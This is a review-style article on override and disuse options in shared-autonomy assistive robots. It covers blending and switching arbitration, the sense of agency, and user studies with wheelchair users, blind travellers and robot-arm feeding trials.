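# Human override and disuse options in shared-autonomy robots

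## What override and disuse mean in shared autonomy

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot's software both influence what the robot does during a task. A common example is a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that someone with limited use of their own arms steers with a joystick. Suppose two cups stand on a table and the user wants the farther one. She pushes the joystick towards it. The software infers her goal from her movements, and because the arm is passing close to the nearer cup, it selects that one and pulls the arm towards it. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes an experiment with nearly this setup, in which the user's goal was the farther of two graspable objects.

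An override is a person's act of stopping, vetoing or replacing what the robot is doing, such as when the user steers the arm herself. Disuse means not using automation that is available, such as when she decides to leave the assistance off from then on. A disuse option is a provided way to do the task without the automation. For an arm like this one, it is usually teleoperation, which is direct manual control by joystick or screen. Override and disuse options protect the user when the software is wrong, but they also let her reject good help. Most of the research on them is about this trade-off.

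### Blending and switching

A person and a robot can share control by blending or by switching. Under blending, both send commands at every moment and the software combines them into a single motion. Under switching, either the person or the robot has full control at any given time. Arbitration is the rule that turns the two commands into the one the robot carries out.

Dragan and Srinivasa gave blending its usual formula. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write it in this form:

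output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The assistance level α is the robot's share of the blend. At α = 0 the user is teleoperating, and at α = 1 the robot is fully autonomous. The commands are often velocities, though *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) also lists forces and positions. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses β for the robot's share, while *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the user's share.

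Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right, a command of (1, 0), while the robot's command is straight ahead, (0, 1). With α = 0.75, the output is 0.75 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 0.75). The arm moves mostly ahead, about 72 degrees from the direction the user asked for. Collier and colleagues call this the disagreement angle and suggest using it as a running estimate of how much control the user feels she has lost.

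If she now pulls straight back against the robot, with (0, −1), the output is (0, 0.5), and the arm keeps moving forward at half speed. If both sides have the same top speed, the robot's command prevails in any direct conflict once α is above one half. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with blending, the user can always steer out of a standstill, except in contrived cases, such as a robot that always commands the exact opposite of her input with α at the value that cancels the two. The theorem guarantees that she can get the arm moving, but not that she can get it to her cup.

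Many systems tie α to the software's confidence in its guess. That often helps her, because if she keeps pushing the other way, the guess may change or the pull may weaken. This works only if her goal is on the software's list. Jonnavittula and colleagues describe a user who steers an arm towards a refrigerator door that the software has no information about. A conventional system treats her input as a mistake and guides the arm towards one of its known tasks, however many times she tries. Their system hands control back when it does not recognise the task.

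Dragan and Srinivasa treat switching as the special case in which α jumps between 0 and 1. The most important feature of a switching system is who may change the mode. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) separates human-initiative control, where only the person may change it, from systems where only the machine may and from mixed-initiative control, where both may. A change of control from robot to person is a takeover if the person starts it and a handover if the robot requests it or both sides agree on it. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) criticize most rules for blending and switching because they ignore how likely the person is to step in. They call this likelihood override propensity and estimate it from the interventions they observe.

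Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently, which matters when comparing studies. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found little consensus even on what counts as shared control. A 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, *Shared Control/Autonomy*, traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. "Shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later, also largely in space robotics, and some early papers used the two terms interchangeably. Later writers tried to distinguish them. One proposal in the survey reserves "shared control" for systems whose autonomy the person adjusts by hand and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust their own. Collier and colleagues call their arm shared autonomy, but it would be shared control under this proposal because users set α with a dial.

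Hagenow and colleagues drop the distinction and search for both terms. They kept 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 32 use input blending and 12 use traded control, their name for switching. By contrast, *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) refers to "shared-control (or traded-control)" systems as if the two terms meant the same thing. The counts in Hagenow's survey come from only three publication venues and leave out the main conference on human-robot interaction, so they are a rough guide to what engineers build and a less reliable guide to what researchers have tested on people.

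### Forms of human authority

The table lists forms of human authority from weakest to strongest, with each row leaving the robot less control than the row above it.

| Form | What it requires of the person | What it requires of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the assistance | Judging how much help suits the moment | A setting that works during the task and shows its current value |
| Vetoing an action | Recognising a bad action before it happens | Advance notice of the action and time to refuse it |
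| Pausing | Noticing trouble, without having to know the remedy | A safe state to wait in and a way to resume |
| Taking over | Noticing trouble and doing the task by hand for a while | Manual controls that respond at once, and software that stops competing |
| Switching off for good | Doing the task without help from then on | A complete manual route, and automation that stays off |

These categories overlap in practice. The dial in the study by Collier and colleagues started at 0.5, and users could turn it at any point while a screen showed the current percentage. Turning the dial down to zero amounts to a takeover.

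Vetoes are hard to apply to blending, because a blending robot adds a small correction many times a second and never proposes an action that the user could refuse. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user reaching for a tissue with a cup nearby. The software has correctly identified the tissue as her target, but the movement it adds would look much the same if it had chosen the cup, so she can't tell whether there is anything to veto. A robot can also veto a person's commands. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots in rough terrain, describes safeguarded teleoperation, in which the robot checks each human command against its sensors and suppresses the dangerous ones. Robotics papers often call this an override too, which can confuse readers who expect the person to do the overriding.

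A pause sounds like the easiest thing to provide, and yet the most natural way to ask for one, letting go of the joystick, has opposite effects on different robots. The arm that Collier and colleagues used moves only while the user is moving the joystick, so letting go stops it. On the arm that Liu and colleagues built, letting go gives the robot full control, and they intend this as a convenient way to delegate once the user sees that the robot has understood. Somebody who learned on the first arm and let go of the second in alarm would get the reverse of what she wanted. (The separate emergency stop is a matter for safety standards.)

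Taking over requires more of the person. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes a system in which clicking on the robot's video picture to steer also cancels the destination the robot was driving to, so the two commands never conflict. The operator still needs the skill to control the robot. A robot hand can move and turn in six independent ways, but a typical joystick controls only two or three of them at a time, which is why people wanted assistance in the first place.

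The same problem limits the option to switch off the assistance. This option formally gives the user the most authority, but its usefulness depends on how well the user can do the task manually. If someone cannot manage a spoon by joystick, switching off the assistance means not eating, and a good pause button may help that person more than a right to full manual control. Users can also exercise authority before the task starts. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites end-user programming, in which the user writes the robot's instructions and the robot then carries them out alone, as a case where more independence for the robot need not mean less control for the person.

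### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for how people treat automation comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation, so an operator who turns it off for a minute is still using it. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or accept bad decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so when operators neglect a function, the cause may lie mainly with the people who introduced it.

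Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, and people can have some reason to ignore even an accurate detector when hazards are rare. If a collision detector on a robot arm catches 99 percent of real hazards and wrongly halts the arm in only 1 percent of safe movements, and one movement in a thousand is hazardous, a thousand movements will produce about one justified halt and ten needless ones. About ten of every eleven halts are therefore needless. Whether it is reasonable to switch the detector off depends on how bad a collision would be and how disruptive a halt is.

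The word "underutilization" implies that the person should have used the automation more, and later writers kept that judgment. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, equate disuse with under-use. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes it to inappropriate choices, as when an operator misjudges the value of the automated or the manual method or does not notice that there is a choice. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), who interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, note that people commonly apply the term where the automation would have helped, but that switching it off can also be necessary to avert an accident. It seems better to use "disuse" to mean only that the person did not use what was available, and to ask separately whether that was wise.

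Users often had good reason not to use the assistance. An arm that keeps reaching for the cup is no use to someone who wants the refrigerator opened. In the caregiver study, some participants reasonably stopped using the autonomous function when it failed or lagged. Others stayed with the arrow keys because they knew them and the results were good enough. They may have been less efficient, but they avoided learning something new for a small gain. Users may also care about things the software does not measure. Lakhnati and colleagues, for example, cite work suggesting that fully autonomous robots may discourage people with motor impairments from using the physical abilities they still have. But disuse is not always right, because people do underrate good automation. To tell whether a user had good reason not to use the assistance, one needs to know what would have happened with it on, and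 a record showing only that it was off does not include that.

### Performance and the feeling of control

Whether assistance "would have helped" depends on what one measures. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, the most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time are also common. The studies are small, with a median of 10 participants among those that had more than two. These measures can disagree, and a robot can score well on all of them without doing what the user wanted. For example, an arm that quickly and smoothly picks up the nearer cup scores well on time, errors and effort even if the user wanted the other cup. Laboratories mostly avoid this problem by telling participants which object to fetch, but at home only the user knows which object they want.

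The user's goal is also not always the best one. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a user who steers the arm towards the worse of two bottles while clearing a table, and it mentions people who choose an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Resisting such a user improves performance if performance means a cleared table with nothing broken, but it is a failure if performance means doing what the user chose. Readers need to know which definition a study uses when it reports that an override reduced performance.

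Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling what happens the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* separates control of one's own body from control of outside events, and only the second is relevant to operating a robot. The leading account, the comparator model, holds that the brain predicts the result of each action and compares it with sensory feedback. The sense of agency arises when the two match and weakens when they don't. On this account, blending should weaken it, because the arm goes somewhere other than where the user pointed it. Collier and colleagues did find less sense of agency at higher levels of assistance.

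But the feeling of control can rise while actual control falls. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the target. The students rated their control higher in those trials, although the computer carried out fewer of their commands. This happened when the dot responded with a delay of 400 or 700 milliseconds, but not at 100 milliseconds, when people could easily see what their key presses did. The program only ignored wrong commands and never added movements of its own, which may be why the result differs from the one with the robot arm.

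In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) went further and told their 24 participants that a moving circle would often stop by itself, whatever they pressed. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants still rated their control over the stop at about 5.8 in trials where the key did nothing, against 6.8 where it worked as a brake. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, the rating rose to 6.08, even though the flash gave them no control. The gain is small, and the screen task was far simpler than steering a robot arm. Conversely, a user with a working stop button beside a fast autonomous arm has the authority to halt it at any moment, but may feel that she is controlling nothing.

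## Why users say they want to take control

Wheelchair users, blind travellers, older people and others have told researchers why they would want to overrule a robot or do without its help. They give about six reasons. They want to correct the robot's mistakes, pursue goals it doesn't know about, and keep control of tasks that may be too risky to leave to a machine. They also distrust outsiders who program or operate the robot, and they want privacy. Some enjoy a task, take pride in it or worry about losing the ability to do it. Better software could deal with mistakes and misunderstood goals, but someone who likes steering her own wheelchair would want to steer it even if the robot never erred.

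### Mistakes and unknown goals

*Beyond Omakase* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence. In the study, 13 blind participants walked four routes through a crowded museum with a suitcase-shaped robot that drives itself to a destination. They could follow it passively, ask it questions or take control, and could switch at any time. The passive mode was called "omakase", a Japanese word for leaving the choice to someone else. An experimenter walked behind and answered participants' questions on the robot's behalf.

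The robot prioritizes safety and often stops in crowds. Participants usually asked a question before they gave an order. When people were standing in the way, 89 percent of switches out of following were to asking questions, and 89 percent of switches out of questioning were to taking control, mostly to get people to move. When passers-by were only crossing, 79 percent of switches out of questioning were back to following. One woman asked what was wrong, heard that the robot was trying a detour because people had just crossed, and went back to following it. Participants who seemed to want control often wanted to know what was going on. The figures for standing crowds need care because two actors blocked the way on every route, leaving participants little choice but to ask them to step aside.

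Users gave other commands because of goals the robot had no information about. Its planner searched for the path that best met its programmed criteria, but one woman told it to keep to the edge of the walkway because touching the wall reassured her. In queues, 59 percent of commands were to follow somebody. One participant doubted that the robot could reliably detect whether people were queuing, and ten of the 13 preferred to ask bystanders themselves.

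Users may want control because they don't know where a device is taking them. Ranganeni, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers*, tested Glide with nine people who were blind or had low vision. The user pushes Glide, a handle on a small wheeled base that steers and brakes by itself. In one mode, it steered participants to a destination the researchers had set. In the other, it braked at each junction so they could choose a direction. About 75 percent were comfortable with the path when Glide chose all of it, and all were comfortable when they chose the turns themselves. But everyone tried the mode without choices first, so practice may explain some of the difference. One participant felt hesitant in that mode because they didn't know the destination. Choosing the turns took more thought, however, and some participants preferred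 to leave it to Glide. Because the wheels have no motor, users could easily correct errors in either mode, such as by stopping, backing up and straightening Glide when it brushed against a wall.

### Outsiders and high stakes

A robot that acts on its own usually runs a program someone else wrote, so it is hard to tell whether people are bothered by the robot's autonomy or by who programmed it. *Preserving Sense of Agency* describes a survey that tried to separate the two. The researchers showed 21 people a 90-second video of a household robot, the Hello Robot Stretch, and then described four versions of it in text and pictures. The user steers the user-driven version by remote control. The user-taught version learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone. The factory-programmed version also works alone, but the manufacturer wrote its program. A hired professional steers the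 operator-driven version remotely.

Participants imagined using each version and rated six statements from 1 to 5, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. The average rating served as the measure of their sense of agency. A regression on these scores predicts 3.365 for the user-driven robot. The prediction falls by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, both reductions apply, but 0.980 is added back.

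| Version | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| User-taught | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Factory-programmed | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Operator-driven | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

Control by a third party therefore reduces a user's agency more than twice as much as robot autonomy does. The six statements suggest why. A user who has taught the robot no longer steers it, but she still formed the intention, knows roughly what will happen and can take responsibility for the result. If a stranger controls the robot, she may lose all of that.

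In the regression, participants who wrote that they trusted the third party rated their agency 1.250 higher, which raises the estimate for the operator-driven robot to 2.6. On these figures, people lose about as much agency when they hand the controls to a trusted person as when they hand the task to a robot they have taught. The study inferred trust from written comments and did not vary it, so people who trust strangers may also give higher ratings for other reasons.

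The 0.980 is less informative than it looks, because without it the predicted rating for the factory-programmed robot would be about 0.5, below the lowest possible rating. Some of the apparent overlap between autonomy and outside involvement may only reflect ratings that could not go any lower.

Participants also read that they could take over the user-taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it did. The description of the factory-programmed robot offered no such control and said the robot might start chores without a command. The option to override may therefore explain part of the one-point gap between the two robots, but the survey could not test this because it included no factory-programmed robot with a takeover control.

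Participants then ranked the four versions for eight household tasks, of which the researchers analysed six. They preferred the two autonomous versions for watering plants and fetching the mail, and more than 90 percent of those who stressed the low risk ranked one of these first. They overwhelmingly chose the user-driven robot for making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching prescribed medication after surgery, and the factory-programmed one came last. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. Participants also wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot was helping than when a person was.

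Feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between. Participants most often wanted to drive the robot themselves. As a fallback, a small majority preferred the professional operator, while 43 percent preferred the user-taught robot. One participant compared the operator to a pet sitter, and another thought a human at the controls would leave the mother less lonely. Roughly one in five participants, only about four people, mentioned distrust of third parties, and all of them ranked the user-taught robot above the professional.

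More than a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about an outside operator handling the plants and the mail. These concerns included privacy, because a stranger would see their packages and perhaps their address. One participant would trust an operator with the plants only if that person was also "a plant person".

Privacy can also make a robot more welcome than a human carer. *WeHelp* (2024) reports an interview with a 70-year-old wheelchair user who had had a stroke, and her daughter. The wheelchair user found it embarrassing to go to the bathroom with a carer she didn't know and thought a robot would be more comfortable. Presumably that depends on nobody watching through the robot's camera. Someone with her concerns might therefore choose an autonomous robot over a human-operated one, even for the task where a failure would be worst for her.

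### Doing the task oneself

Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) interviewed 12 powered-wheelchair users and four caregivers in Montreal for *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers' Perspectives*. They showed participants a four-minute video of a wheelchair that could avoid obstacles, follow a planned route or follow a person. Users wanted to keep doing what they could already do. Half saw a use for route following, while the others said that everyone has to find their way through a shopping centre and they wanted to keep doing it themselves.

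A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy feared that a self-driving wheelchair "could make me lazy". He also thought it would react faster than he could if someone suddenly appeared round a corner. These views are compatible because he could let the chair brake for him and still do the driving. A 25-year-old woman trusted her own hands more than the chair's automatic responses. Her reason was as much about performance as pride, since she expected that pressing a touch screen and waiting for the chair to respond would take longer than steering.

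Some blind participants in *Beyond Omakase* also linked control to their relations with other people. One said that "people should be the ones in control", provided they understand the situation. Another worried that bystanders would stop offering help if a robot seemed to do everything, or would conclude that blind people can't do anything alone. An autonomous robot could have these effects even if it navigated perfectly.

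Lakhnati and colleagues cite related evidence from workplaces. In some research, people preferred workplace robots to be equipment and so preferred non-autonomous ones. In another study, manual control was associated with fewer stress symptoms and a lower heart rate than autonomous operation. Factory workers might have further reasons to want control, since an employer usually chooses the robot and sets the pace. A general preference about workplace robots also doesn't establish what these workers would want from the robot at their own station.

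### The control people ask for

People rarely ask for control over everything. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, participants talked more about when the furniture should act and how it should ask than about what it could do. They worried that it might surprise or hurt them.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what care-home residents, relatives and other groups said about robots that encourage residents to attend therapy. All the groups put the resident's choice above care, and one relative said that "ultimately the human decides". Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate a resident before accepting a refusal. This is a disagreement about the resident's veto, because a robot that keeps persuading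 can wear down someone who has already said no.

| Study | Who answered | Control they wanted | What they would leave to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Omakase* | Blind museum visitors | Answers about why it stopped, and commands to wait, take a detour or follow someone | Getting past people who are walking by |
| Ranganeni and colleagues | Blind and low-vision people | Choice of route in some places, and a faster pace | Finding the way in crowded or unfamiliar places |
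| Kairy and colleagues | Powered-wheelchair users | A choice of which features to have | Avoiding obstacles, backing out of lifts, driving when tired |
| *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* | Participants in a furniture design study | Explicit confirmation before it moves or closes a drawer, and notice of what it will do and why | Helping unasked when their hands are full, or with routines such as medication |
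| *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* | Care-home residents | A say in which services the robot provides | For one resident, deciding where the robot goes |
| *WeHelp* | A stroke survivor and her daughter | Control of the robot for harder jobs, such as opening a door | Help in the bathroom |

Most of these requests are for information, a veto or a choice of settings, and few are for driving the robot by hand. Participants in the household survey did want to drive the robot themselves when the stakes were high, but they could choose only among four versions. None of the four was an autonomous robot that showed the snack's ingredients and waited for approval, which might have satisfied many of the people who ranked the user-driven robot first.

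### When people prefer to leave it to the robot

Nine of the 13 museum participants agreed that they wanted to follow the robot, given its current abilities. All 13 also wanted to be able to question and command it. These preferences are compatible, because people can value an override even if they don't expect to use it most of the time. Some participants had social reasons for letting the robot act. One woman sometimes doesn't feel like asking strangers for help, and another would find it less embarrassing for the robot to play music or announce itself than to call out herself.

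Other people doubt their own ability. Some respondents to the household survey rated the user-driven robot lower because they weren't sure they could operate it well. In *Wheelchair as a nexus*, an interview study with older stroke survivors in China, one nursing-home resident feared losing control of an electric wheelchair. The resident felt safer in a manual one but found it troublesome to rely on a caregiver every time.

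Users' abilities also change. Two of the Montreal participants with multiple sclerosis did not yet see much need for an intelligent wheelchair but expected one to be useful if their condition got worse. A disuse option could therefore stop being useful to them within a few years.

Requests for permission can annoy people too. Lakhnati and colleagues had 12 participants give spoken orders to three simulated robots in virtual reality. Several were surprised when a robot they had told to pick up an object asked if it could go to the object first. They felt the order already covered this. Participants in the furniture study wanted the opposite, probably because a cabinet that moves without warning can hurt somebody, while a virtual robot fetching a key can't.

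A few people hold back out of politeness. One care-home resident didn't want to burden the robot too much, and some household respondents worried about wasting a professional operator's time on trivial chores. People like this may put up with a robot's mistakes even when they are allowed to correct it.

In the Glide study, four of the nine participants would use the self-steering mode in unfamiliar or crowded places, two would use it all the time, and one would never use it. Ranganeni and colleagues concluded that users should be able to choose between modes. *Preserving Sense of Agency* cites this study and one on robot-assisted feeding for the claim that fully autonomous robots are undesirable in the settings of both studies, but the Glide results don't support a claim that strong.

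### Limits of stated preference

These studies are small, and several used convenience samples. Of the household survey's 21 respondents, 18 were women, nearly all had some college education, and all were between 18 and 34. The researchers call for further work with physically disabled people, who would depend on such a robot far more than a student who can make the snack herself and loses little by rejecting the robot's help.

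The household respondents and the wheelchair users had also never used the robots they were judging, so their answers depended on what they pictured. Kairy and colleagues compare their results with earlier interviews in which mobility-device users over 65 thought collision avoidance less useful against moving obstacles. Those interviewees had only a description of the system in words, while the Montreal participants had watched a video of a wheelchair avoiding people. The Montreal interviewer was an occupational therapist with close ties to the wheelchair community, and some participants may have given positive answers to please her. Even so, only half of the wheelchair users said they would use the chair if it were available.

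Distrust reported in a questionnaire is also hard to interpret. In *Creating trustworthy robots*, Desai, Stubbs and colleagues (2009) used results from a preliminary web questionnaire to illustrate biases that autonomous robots may have to overcome before users trust them. "Bias" may be too strong a word, because someone who distrusts a robot she has never used may only be cautious. Her answers can't show whether she would still distrust the robot after it had worked well for a month.

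Experience with the robot could make people more or less likely to follow it. One man in the museum study expected people to follow the robot less as they became more skilled with it, even in queues. Others might follow it more once they had seen it work.

Respondents in the household survey and the wheelchair interviews could also say they wanted control without the effort of exercising it. For example, they could insist on preparing the allergic child's snack by remote control without having to open a jar with a robot's gripper.

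## Experiments that blend human and robot commands

People in a blending experiment, unlike those in a survey, steer the robot for whatever share of the work it leaves to them, so researchers can compare the time and effort that control takes with how much control people feel they have. When the robot has the right goal, more assistance usually makes a task quicker or easier, and it often lowers people's ratings of how much control they have. But people don't always prefer the version that gives them more control, and in some experiments assistance made them feel more in control.

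### Early experiments with robot arms

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa describe an experiment in which eight students steered a robot by moving their own arms in front of a tracking system. Timid assistance never took full control, while aggressive assistance took over once the software's confidence passed a threshold. On hard tasks, all the students preferred aggressive assistance if the robot was heading for the right object. If it was heading for the wrong one, which added about 30 seconds to a task, they clearly preferred timid assistance. They disagreed about easy tasks in which the robot was heading for the right object. Some chose timid assistance for these, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Preferences mostly followed speed, with a correlation of 0.66.

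Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tune a robot's assistance. Between attempts they asked for more or less help, and an operator adjusted how confident the software had to be before it helped and how much of the control it could take. Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds of tuning. In seven rounds, people settled on a setting that was slower than the maximum assistance they had already tried. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users don't always optimize for performance. That seems right, but in the other 27 rounds the chosen setting was not clearly slower, and some of the seven may be noise, since each average came from only three attempts.

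The injured participants increased the assistance in their second round of tuning, while the uninjured ones reduced it even though their performance got worse. Four people is a very small group, but it makes sense that someone who finds the joystick easy would accept taking a little longer in exchange for control, and someone who finds it hard would not.

Confidence-based blending gives little help until the software is fairly sure of the user's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, built a method that helps towards all the likely goals at once. If there are three bites of food on a plate, for example, the fork has to point downwards whichever one the user wants, so the robot can start turning it straight away. They compared this method with teleoperation, ordinary blending and full autonomy. The analysis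 covers 22 able-bodied people who used a robot arm to spear a bite.

Users rated their control lower at each step from teleoperation to blending, continuous assistance and full autonomy, yet they ranked continuous assistance above blending. Blending helped only 31 percent of the time, mostly after the user had already done the hard part of turning the fork. It was not significantly faster than teleoperation, so users gave up some control for little benefit. Full autonomy was fastest, but the robot chose the bite, and one user complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. The low ratings for full autonomy therefore reflect the wrong food as well as the loss of control.

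In a simpler grasping task with ten people with robotics experience, continuous assistance was again faster than blending. This time users leaned towards blending, though not significantly, and one disliked feeling that continuous assistance had "a mind of its own". This fits the earlier result with the eight students that people accept a loss of control more readily when the task is hard.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments. The robot did all the moving, even in the version with the least autonomy, so it did not blend human and robot commands. In that version, the person chose how the robot should spear the fruit, and how and when it should bring the fruit to the mouth. Other versions automated one of these choices. The study found no significant difference between autonomy levels.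 Collier and colleagues cite it as showing that people tended to prefer versions that took more effort but gave them more control, but this claim is too strong because the trend was not significant.

The study also had no comparison with teleoperation, which would have been impractically slow. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without autonomy, said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth, whereas the study's trials averaged a minute and a half.

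### Three weeks of manual or autonomous control

Dragan and Srinivasa, Gopinath, Javdani and Collier all cite one trial as evidence that users like to keep control. It used UCF-MANUS, a commercial robot arm to which the University of Central Florida had added a camera and touch sensors. The ten participants had been living with spinal cord injuries for an average of almost 17 years. Without the arm or another person's help, most of them couldn't pick up any of the six test objects.

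The researchers randomly assigned each participant to manual or autonomous control for three weekly sessions of one to two hours. Manual users moved the gripper with separate commands for each direction and rotation. Autonomous users clicked on an object in the camera image, and the arm reached for it and grasped it. Most people in both groups used a trackball and a switch. Participants fetched objects from one shelf at countertop height and another near the floor.

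Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010) that the autonomous group finished faster and with fewer clicks than the manual group. They don't give average times or clicks, but their charts span about 120 to 200 seconds and up to 50 clicks. The low shelf was significantly harder for the manual group, partly because the gripper blocked their view of the object, but made no significant difference to the autonomous group.

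At the end, participants completed the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale, which runs from −3 to +3. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Subscale | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
| Mean | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

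*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the journal article on the trial, seems to contradict the earlier paper's finding on speed. It reports that completion times were comparable at the end of the study, though autonomous control still took significantly less effort. Practice probably explains the discrepancy. Over the three weeks, manual users became much faster and needed fewer commands, while autonomous users mainly became more consistent. The autonomous group could therefore have been faster over the trial as a whole without being faster at the end.

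By the third week, manual control took people more effort but little or no extra time, so their satisfaction scores for it are weak evidence of whether they would accept a slower robot to keep control. Javdani and colleagues make a similar point about the trial in a footnote.

The difference in satisfaction is also small, at 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.32 if each group had five people. The autonomous group scored higher on self-esteem. Each participant used only one kind of control, so nobody could say which they preferred. In exit interviews, people said they liked being in charge during manual operation and could also benefit from the robot's autonomy.

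A more interesting result concerns failure. Among autonomous users, satisfaction fell steeply as the number of clicks rose, with a correlation of −0.90. Among manual users the correlation was only −0.30. Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. A correlation among about five people can depend on one of them, but the feeding experiment points the same way. Of eight users who failed to spear a bite under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of 19 who failed under teleoperation, only two commented on their own performance. (Others blamed the joystick or their viewpoint.)

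### Five assistance levels and the disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency at five fixed assistance levels (α). Their 24 participants used a joystick to bring a robot arm to a small can of tomato paste. The joystick set the arm's speed, and the blend of human and robot commands set its direction. Participants made five pairs of grasps without knowing α. The second grasp in each pair had an α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, in random order, and the first differed from it by up to 0.4. After each pair, participants judged which grasp had involved more help and answered four questions about the second, such as whether they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

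Most people could detect a difference in α of 0.2 but not of 0.1. Their sense of agency fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range. It did not differ significantly between α values of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 may therefore reduce the user's sense of agency only slightly, if at all, although a study of this size could miss a modest loss.

Collier and colleagues calculate the disagreement angle, their running estimate of lost control, from the user's command and the command the robot carries out:

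θ = arctan2(|output × user|, output · user)

The first term is the size of the cross product of the two commands, and the second is their dot product. A push to the right, (1, 0), comes out as (0.25, 0.75). The cross product then has size 0.75 and the dot product is 0.25, so the angle is 71.6 degrees.

The angle depends on both α and how far apart the two commands were before blending. The next table compares user commands that are 90 degrees and 20 degrees away from the robot's, when the user and robot command the same speed.

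| α | Angle if the commands are 90° apart | Angle if they are 20° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18.4° | 5.0° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 10° |
| 0.75 | 71.6° | 15.0° |
| 1 | 90° | 20° |

A user who mostly agrees with the robot sees less deviation at full autonomy than a user who disagrees with it sees at α = 0.5. If the sense of agency varies with the angle of deviation, the assistance level alone is a poor predictor of agency. The data give some support for this link, since large average angles occurred in grasps where agency was below the neutral point, but the study reports no correlation coefficient.

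The measure can also miss conflict. If the user pulls straight back against the robot at equal speed, the output still points in her direction as long as α is below one half, so the angle is zero. Just above one half, the angle jumps to 180 degrees. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) instead uses one minus the average cosine similarity between the human's and the robot's commands. This would register the conflict at any α. But it gives the same value whether the robot's share is 5 percent or 95 percent, so it measures how much the commands disagree, not which one dominates the output. Protecting the user's agency would probably require both measures.

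### Whether agency and performance trade off

Collier and colleagues argue that there is a tradeoff between agency and performance. Across the 120 rated grasps, average agency had a correlation of 0.52 with path length, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took longer, less efficient routes.

The experiment's design made this result likely. There was only one goal, the software knew its location, and the robot's command always pointed straight at it. At α = 1, the arm follows the shortest path whichever way the user pushes the joystick, so a comparison of path lengths has to favour the robot.

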